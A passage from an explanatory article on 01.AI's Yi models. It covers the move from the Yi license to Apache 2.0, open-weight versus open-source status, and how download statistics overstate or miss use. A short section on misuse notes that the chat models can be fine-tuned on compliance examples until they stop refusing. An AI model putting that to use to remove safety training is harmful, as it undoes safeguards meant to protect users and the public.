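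It is less clear whether the Yi license covers Helpdesk-Mini. The model contains nothing copied from Yi, but the firm trained it on Yi's output, which the license expressly mentions. The firm could argue that a small model for a narrow task does not aim at "similar performance". If that argument fails, the same conditions apply to Helpdesk-Mini. If the firm then also forgets its two-year notice, it must stop using both models and destroy its copies, including those of Helpdesk-Mini, which started from another company's work.

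Under Apache 2.0, the firm can sell Helpdesk-34B in either form without telling 01.AI. It has to include the license, mark the files it changed and keep the existing notices. It can keep its new parameters private or release them with its own terms for the parts it added. If it sues someone claiming that Yi-34B infringes one of its patents, it loses the patent license that came with the model.

Apache 2.0 has no rule about a model's output. It defines a derivative work as one "based on (or derived from)" the original, wording that dates from 2004, long before anyone trained one language model on another's text. Helpdesk-Mini probably falls outside that definition, and the firm probably owes 01.AI nothing for selling it. The license of the other company's base model still applies.

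### Is the attribution sentence a duty?

After the change, 01.AI added a sentence to its documentation: "If you create derivative works based on this model, please include the following attribution". The suggested text names 01.AI and the Yi model used. In requests to developers, Chen called the attribution a recommendation but also said it would "align with the requirement of apache-2.0", so it is unclear whether developers have to include it.

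Under section 4(d) of Apache 2.0, if a work comes with a text file called NOTICE, anyone who distributes a derivative must include a readable copy of the attribution notices in that file. Under the same section, the file's contents are for information only and do not modify the license, so 01.AI cannot use the file to create new obligations.

The Yi-1.5 and Yi-VL repositories contain NOTICE files. Each begins with 01.AI's copyright line and a statement that the work is based on 01.AI's, followed by the same "please include" sentence. On a careful reading, developers must keep the copyright line and the statement of origin, but adding the suggested sentence is optional.

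The date of a download could matter too. According to the edit history of *Yi-VL-6B*, 01.AI added the NOTICE file on June 26, 2024, a month after it changed the license label. Anyone who distributed a derivative between those dates had no NOTICE file to copy from.

### Old terms left in place

The license change was less consistent for Yi-VL, the models that accept images. On May 27, 2024, a 01.AI employee changed Yi-VL-6B's label to Apache 2.0 in *Update README.md* and replaced the reference to the Yi license. In that edit, the employee left in the next sentence, an instruction for commercial users to email the company for permission, although Apache 2.0 doesn't require this.

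Yi-VL-34B had a more serious inconsistency, because its page carried the Apache 2.0 label while its license file, as of January 2025, still contained the *Yi Series Models Community License Agreement* (2023), including the ban on military use. An April 2025 archive of the file's history, *Yi-VL-34B* (2024), shows no edits after January 18, 2024. The repository listing, *Yi-VL-34B*, shows the old license next to a newer NOTICE file that places the model under Apache 2.0.

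01.AI almost certainly meant Apache 2.0 to apply to Yi-VL-34B. Chen wrote that the change covered all Yi models, and Chen-01AI relabeled another user's copy of Yi-VL-34B in *Update README.md with license information*. The leftover license file is most likely an oversight, since the automatic update that replaced the other license files came from the repository for the language models. A company building a product on Yi-VL-34B would still be wise to get written confirmation from 01.AI.

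The old registration form was also still online in February 2026. Its list of models includes Yi-9B, which came out in March 2024, so 01.AI had updated the page after November 2023, the date of the agreement. The list omits Yi-VL. A business no longer needs the form to use the relicensed language models, and filling it in might bind the business by contract to restrictions that Apache 2.0 does not contain.

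Businesses that registered in late 2023 had their first two-year notice due in late 2025. If one of them let the old agreement lapse, it would technically have to destroy its copies, but it could immediately download the same models again under Apache 2.0. 01.AI seems to have little to gain from enforcing this duty.

### Open weights, but not fully open source

01.AI calls its models open source, and Apache 2.0 is an open-source license. But a license covers only what the developer has released, so whether a model is open source also depends on what was released.

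Programmers need the source code to study and change ordinary software. A language model's parameters serve that purpose only in part. They are enough to fine-tune Yi-34B, but a researcher who wants to check whether benchmark questions were in the training text needs the text itself, or at least a detailed description of it. So does a developer who wants to remove certain documents and train the model again.

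The *Yi* entry in the OSAI Index, last updated in December 2025, credits 01.AI with releasing the parameters of both base and chat models under Apache 2.0, but rates Yi poorly on most other points. The compilers found no proper documentation of the pretraining data beyond a mention of the web archive Common Crawl, and no sources for the data used to train the chat model. The repository has code for demonstrations and fine-tuning, but little for the original training.

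The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licenses, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires developers to release the complete training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but they don't have to release all the data itself. Yi meets neither requirement, so "open-weight" describes it more accurately than "open-source".

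### What lifting the limits means for misuse

The old license restricted what people could use the model for, but only by contract. Once someone had downloaded Yi-34B, 01.AI could not see what they did with it or switch it off. If the company learned of misuse and could identify the user, it could only end the agreement and seek compensation. A criminal planning to write scam messages had little reason to worry about that, and fraud remains illegal whatever the license.

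The change matters more for organizations that follow their contracts. A defense contractor could not lawfully build on Yi-34B under the Yi license, but it can under Apache 2.0. 01.AI also gave up the right to object to uses that are legal in the user's own country but that Chinese law or the Yi license's moral standards ruled out.

Relicensing did not affect the safeguards in the models. In the technical report on the first models, Young and colleagues describe filtering the pretraining text to remove personal data and reduce sexual, violent and extremist material. They also fine-tuned the chat models on examples about topics such as self-harm, illegal activity and cybersecurity, and on prompts that imitate attacks on the model.

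These measures protect mainly against casual misuse. The base models went through the filtering but not the safety fine-tuning, so they were not trained to refuse requests. A user who has the chat models' parameters can fine-tune the models on examples of compliance until they stop refusing. Apache 2.0 permits this, and the Yi license did not specifically forbid it if the purpose was acceptable.

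## How much were the models downloaded and used?

Nobody knows exactly how many people use Yi, because anyone may copy an open-weight model's files and pass them on, and 01.AI cannot see what happens afterwards. The available numbers come from the sites that distribute the models. Their download counts include many cases where nobody downloaded a model, and they miss much of the real use.

### What the counters count

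01.AI publishes its models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Each model's page shows its downloads over the past month, and the site also keeps an all-time total. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the servers count every request for a small "query file", which by default is the settings file, config.json. This avoids counting one download many times, since a model's parameters may fill many large files. But a request also counts when a program only checks whether the settings have changed, and Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* confirms that the figures include repeated requests by the same user.

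If a company's nightly software test checks the settings file on Hugging Face before loading Yi-34B from the company's own disk, the test adds about 30 downloads a month without fetching any parameters. If another company downloads the model once and installs it on 500 servers, the counter rises by one.

Hugging Face's public counters show about 20 times as many downloads as a stricter count, which gives an idea of how inflated they are. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counted 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025, allowing at most one download per user per day and leaving out models with fewer than 200 downloads. The public counters added up to 45.4 billion on October 1, 2025, according to the community article *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025).

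Automatic requests add the most to the download counts of old models. The model-serving program vLLM loads a small Meta model called OPT-125M in its automated tests, although hardly anyone uses that model now. In many of their rankings, Longpre and colleagues therefore count only downloads made within a year of a model's creation. That rule would exclude every Yi download in 2026.

All-time totals can also go down. A user reported such drops in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, and a reply advised treating them as corrections to the counter.

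01.AI's download count excludes other copies of Yi. Hugging Face is not accessible in mainland China, so users there need other sources, such as Alibaba's ModelScope or the copy of Yi-34B on GitCode. Many people elsewhere prefer compressed versions from volunteers. The documentation page *Yi* for Xinference, a program for running models, shows that it fetches Yi-34B from a volunteer called TheBloke, who offers it at 12 levels of compression. Those downloads are counted under TheBloke. Longpre and colleagues found that three such repackagers received over 22 percent of the recent downloads they measured across all models.

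Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer, has its own library of mostly compressed copies and counts downloads from it as "pulls". GitHub stars and Hugging Face likes are closer to bookmarks. Each account can give a project only one, so they are harder to inflate by accident, but people can star or like a project they never run.

### The figures for Yi

A July 2026 copy of the Hugging Face page for *Yi-1.5-34B-Chat* shows 16,220 downloads in the previous month, and an August 2026 copy of the page for *Yi-Coder-9B-Chat* shows 9,775. Both models were about two years old by then. The Yi-1.5-34B-Chat page lists 100 Spaces, which are small web applications on Hugging Face, though the round number may be a display limit.

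Ollama's totals go back further. The "Yi" column combines the first language models with Yi-1.5, because Ollama lists them under one name. The column does not include Yi-VL.

| Date | Yi pulls | Yi-Coder pulls |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | – | 59,900 |
| December 2024 | 249,100 | – |
| February 2025 | 264,800 | – |
| March 2025 | – | 77,000 |
| Early January 2026 | 370,000 | 149,700 |
| Early February 2026 | – | 337,400 |
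| Early March 2026 | – | 432,400 |
| May 2026 | – | 432,100 |
| June 2026 | 1,200,000 | – |

Yi-Coder's pulls on Ollama grew steadily until the start of 2026, by about 6,500 a month between the November 2024 count and the January 2026 count on Ollama's *yi-coder:9b-base* page. The model then gained 188,000 pulls in roughly one month, according to Ollama's *yi-coder:9b-base-fp16* page, and another 95,000 in the next. After that the growth stopped, and by May Ollama showed 300 fewer pulls than in March.

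Yi's pull count on Ollama also jumped. From February 2025 it grew by about 10,000 a month, reaching 370,000 on the *yi:34b-q6_K* page. By June 2026 the *yi:6b* page showed 1.2 million, so more than two thirds of all recorded pulls came in the previous five months.

An automated system that pulled the models repeatedly, or a change in how Ollama counts downloads, would explain the increase better than new users would. Ollama had not updated either entry for more than a year, and real interest in Yi-Coder would be unlikely to triple its total in two months and then disappear. The figures up to January 2026 are therefore the better guide to demand.

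Even those figures probably include repeat downloads. They also combine downloads under the old and new licenses. The page for the 6-bit version of Yi-34B still carried version 2.0 of the Yi license in January 2026, more than a year and a half after 01.AI switched to Apache 2.0.

Yi-34B also saw modest use on hosted services. NVIDIA offered it in its model catalogue by December 2023. On Replicate, which runs models for customers and charges for computing time, the base model had been run about 4,000 times by December 2025, or about 160 times a month since it first appeared there.

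### Yi beside Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models using Hugging Face's counters, with some filtering of suspicious spikes in the older data. It also measured each family's share of new derivative models, using the label where developers name the parent model. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) recorded which model families each research paper used.

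| Family | Downloads by March 2026 | Share of new derivatives, February 2026 | Share of papers that used a single family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 942.1 million | 69% | 22.0% |
| Llama | 476.0 million | 11% | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek | 128.2 million (January) | – | 3.0% |

Lambert and Brand include 13 Chinese developers in their regional comparison, but not 01.AI. No Yi model appears in their lists of the ten most downloaded models in each size class, but they may not have tracked Yi. The community article on the 50 most downloaded organizations and individuals is a fairer test because it covered every account on the site. 01.AI is not on that list either, while Alibaba ranked 12th and DeepSeek 42nd.

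Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of similar size, came out in September 2024, four months after Yi-1.5-34B-Chat, and had 22.2 million downloads by May 2026. It averaged 1.1 million downloads a month, about 70 times as many as Yi-1.5-34B-Chat had in one month of 2026. Yi-1.5-34B-Chat was presumably downloaded more often when it was new, so the lifetime ratio may be smaller. At its 2026 rate, it would take about 80 years to reach 15.5 million downloads, the total for the tenth most downloaded model in its size class.

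In October 2025, before the odd jump in Yi-Coder's count, Ollama showed 2.3 million pulls for DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 million for the much newer Qwen3-Coder and fewer than 150,000 for Yi-Coder. DeepSeek-Coder had been available for longer, but Yi-Coder-9B had roughly matched the largest DeepSeek-Coder model on benchmarks and was far easier to run. Yi-Coder's good scores for its size were evidently not enough to make it comparably popular.

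Yi is rare in research as well. According to the figures in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Chinese families made up 60.5 percent of the open-weight models that researchers chose. If that share applies to the papers that used only one family, Qwen and DeepSeek account for nearly all of it, and less than 2 percent of those papers used any other Chinese family, including Yi.

Qwen's lead has grown since. A Hugging Face report from August 2026 put Qwen's downloads on the site that year at about 2.045 billion, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). The report also counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, 4.7 times as many as for Llama, according to Constellation Research.

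Alibaba claims more than 3 billion downloads across all platforms. CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, presents this as a cumulative total, but *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) describes it as the total for six months. Even Alibaba's figure is therefore useful only for rough comparisons.

### What other developers built on Yi

One of the more important uses of Yi was as a base for other models, which isn't reflected in download counts for 01.AI's own files. The best known of these models is probably LLaVA-NeXT-34B, the image model that overtook Yi-VL in January 2024. Nous Research, an American group, had fine-tuned Yi-34B into a chat model, and the LLaVA team used that version as the language part of its system. Anyone who runs LLaVA-NeXT-34B therefore runs a modified copy of Yi-34B, but the download counts toward LLaVA's total. Longpre and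 colleagues correct for this in some of their analyses by crediting downloads of a derivative to the developer of the original model.

Companies and individuals adapted the text models too. The Chinese robot maker OrionStar built a chat model on Yi-34B. Yi-Ko-6B is a Korean adaptation of the small model. Its maker attached the *Yi Series Models Community License Agreement* and added a condition that commercial users needed one license from 01.AI and another, by email, from the maker.

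Such families of derivatives are common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced the lineage of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found 146 derivatives of a single IBM model, granite-3.1. Derivatives can have their own derivatives, as LLaVA-NeXT-34B shows, so a base model can remain influential after interest in it fades.

Researchers mostly studied Yi or compared other models with it. *The Fine Line* (2024) tested versions of Yi-34B saved during its training. 01.AI publicly released only finished models, so this work apparently needed access that ordinary users did not have.

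Alibaba, ByteDance and the WeChat researchers included Yi-Coder in their comparisons. These measured how well it performed, but they give little evidence of whether programmers had adopted it.

### Did use rise after the license change?

Removing the registration form and the ban on competing products should have made Yi more attractive to businesses, but the public figures do not show whether it did.

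Likes on Hugging Face are weak evidence of how much Yi-34B was used. Its page showed about 1,270 likes in July 2024, nine months after release and less than two months after the change of license, and about 1,290 by May 2025. Nearly all the likes therefore came early, mostly under the old terms. Many of the derivatives also date from that period, which is why 01.AI had to ask so many developers to change their labels. But likes reflect attention from individuals, and a company's legal approval of a model under Apache 2.0 is unlikely to show up in them.

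Ollama's counts for Yi begin in December 2024, too late to compare downloads before and after the license change. Yi-1.5 and Yi-Coder were released under the Apache license, so their downloads don't allow that comparison either. Any rise in the whole family's downloads in May 2024 could have come from the license, the better models or the publicity around a launch.

Yi-34B-200K would be a better test of whether the license change affected downloads. Its parameters stayed the same when its license changed, and Yi-1.5 offered no replacement for its long context window. If its downloads rose in June 2024 while those of similar long-context models did not, the license change would be a plausible cause. Longpre and colleagues have published weekly download histories up to August 2025 that could be used for this comparison.

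The history of Llama suggests that licensing had a limited effect on adoption if developers wanted a model enough. Meta also wrote its own license with conditions on commercial use, yet Llama led the field in downloads and derivatives for a time. Lambert and Brand even list the license among the reasons for Llama's success, along with its range of sizes.

### The end of the open releases

Timing probably mattered more. In January 2024, when Yi-34B was among the strongest open models, Qwen accounted for only 1 percent of new derivatives. Lambert and Brand trace Qwen's rise to Qwen2.5, released in September 2024, two weeks after Yi-Coder. Alibaba followed it with Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, each in many sizes, while 01.AI's Hugging Face profile in 2026 still listed Yi-Coder as its newest series. The latest item in the news list of 01.AI's code repository, *Building the Next Generation of Open-Source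 and Bilingual LLMs*, is a set of tutorials from July 2024.

Hugging Face (2026) reported that engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average, and that organizations that stagnate tend to lose share to those that release updates frequently.

01.AI continued to develop models after it stopped releasing open-weight ones. In October 2024 it introduced Yi-Lightning, which it advertised as the first Chinese model to pass the May 2024 version of GPT-4o in Chatbot Arena. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Yi (01.AI)*, Yi-Lightning was closed and available only through 01.AI's paid interface, like Yi-Large before it. The company then formed a joint laboratory with Alibaba Cloud and moved toward business services built on other companies' models, including DeepSeek's, so it had less reason to spend money on training its own open models.

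The older Yi models have fallen far behind newer ones. Epoch AI gives Yi-34B a score of 117 on its combined scale, nine points below the original GPT-4, while the best score in October 2026 was 169. New projects in 2026 would have little reason to use Yi-34B, so much of its remaining traffic probably comes from existing software, repeated experiments and automated requests.
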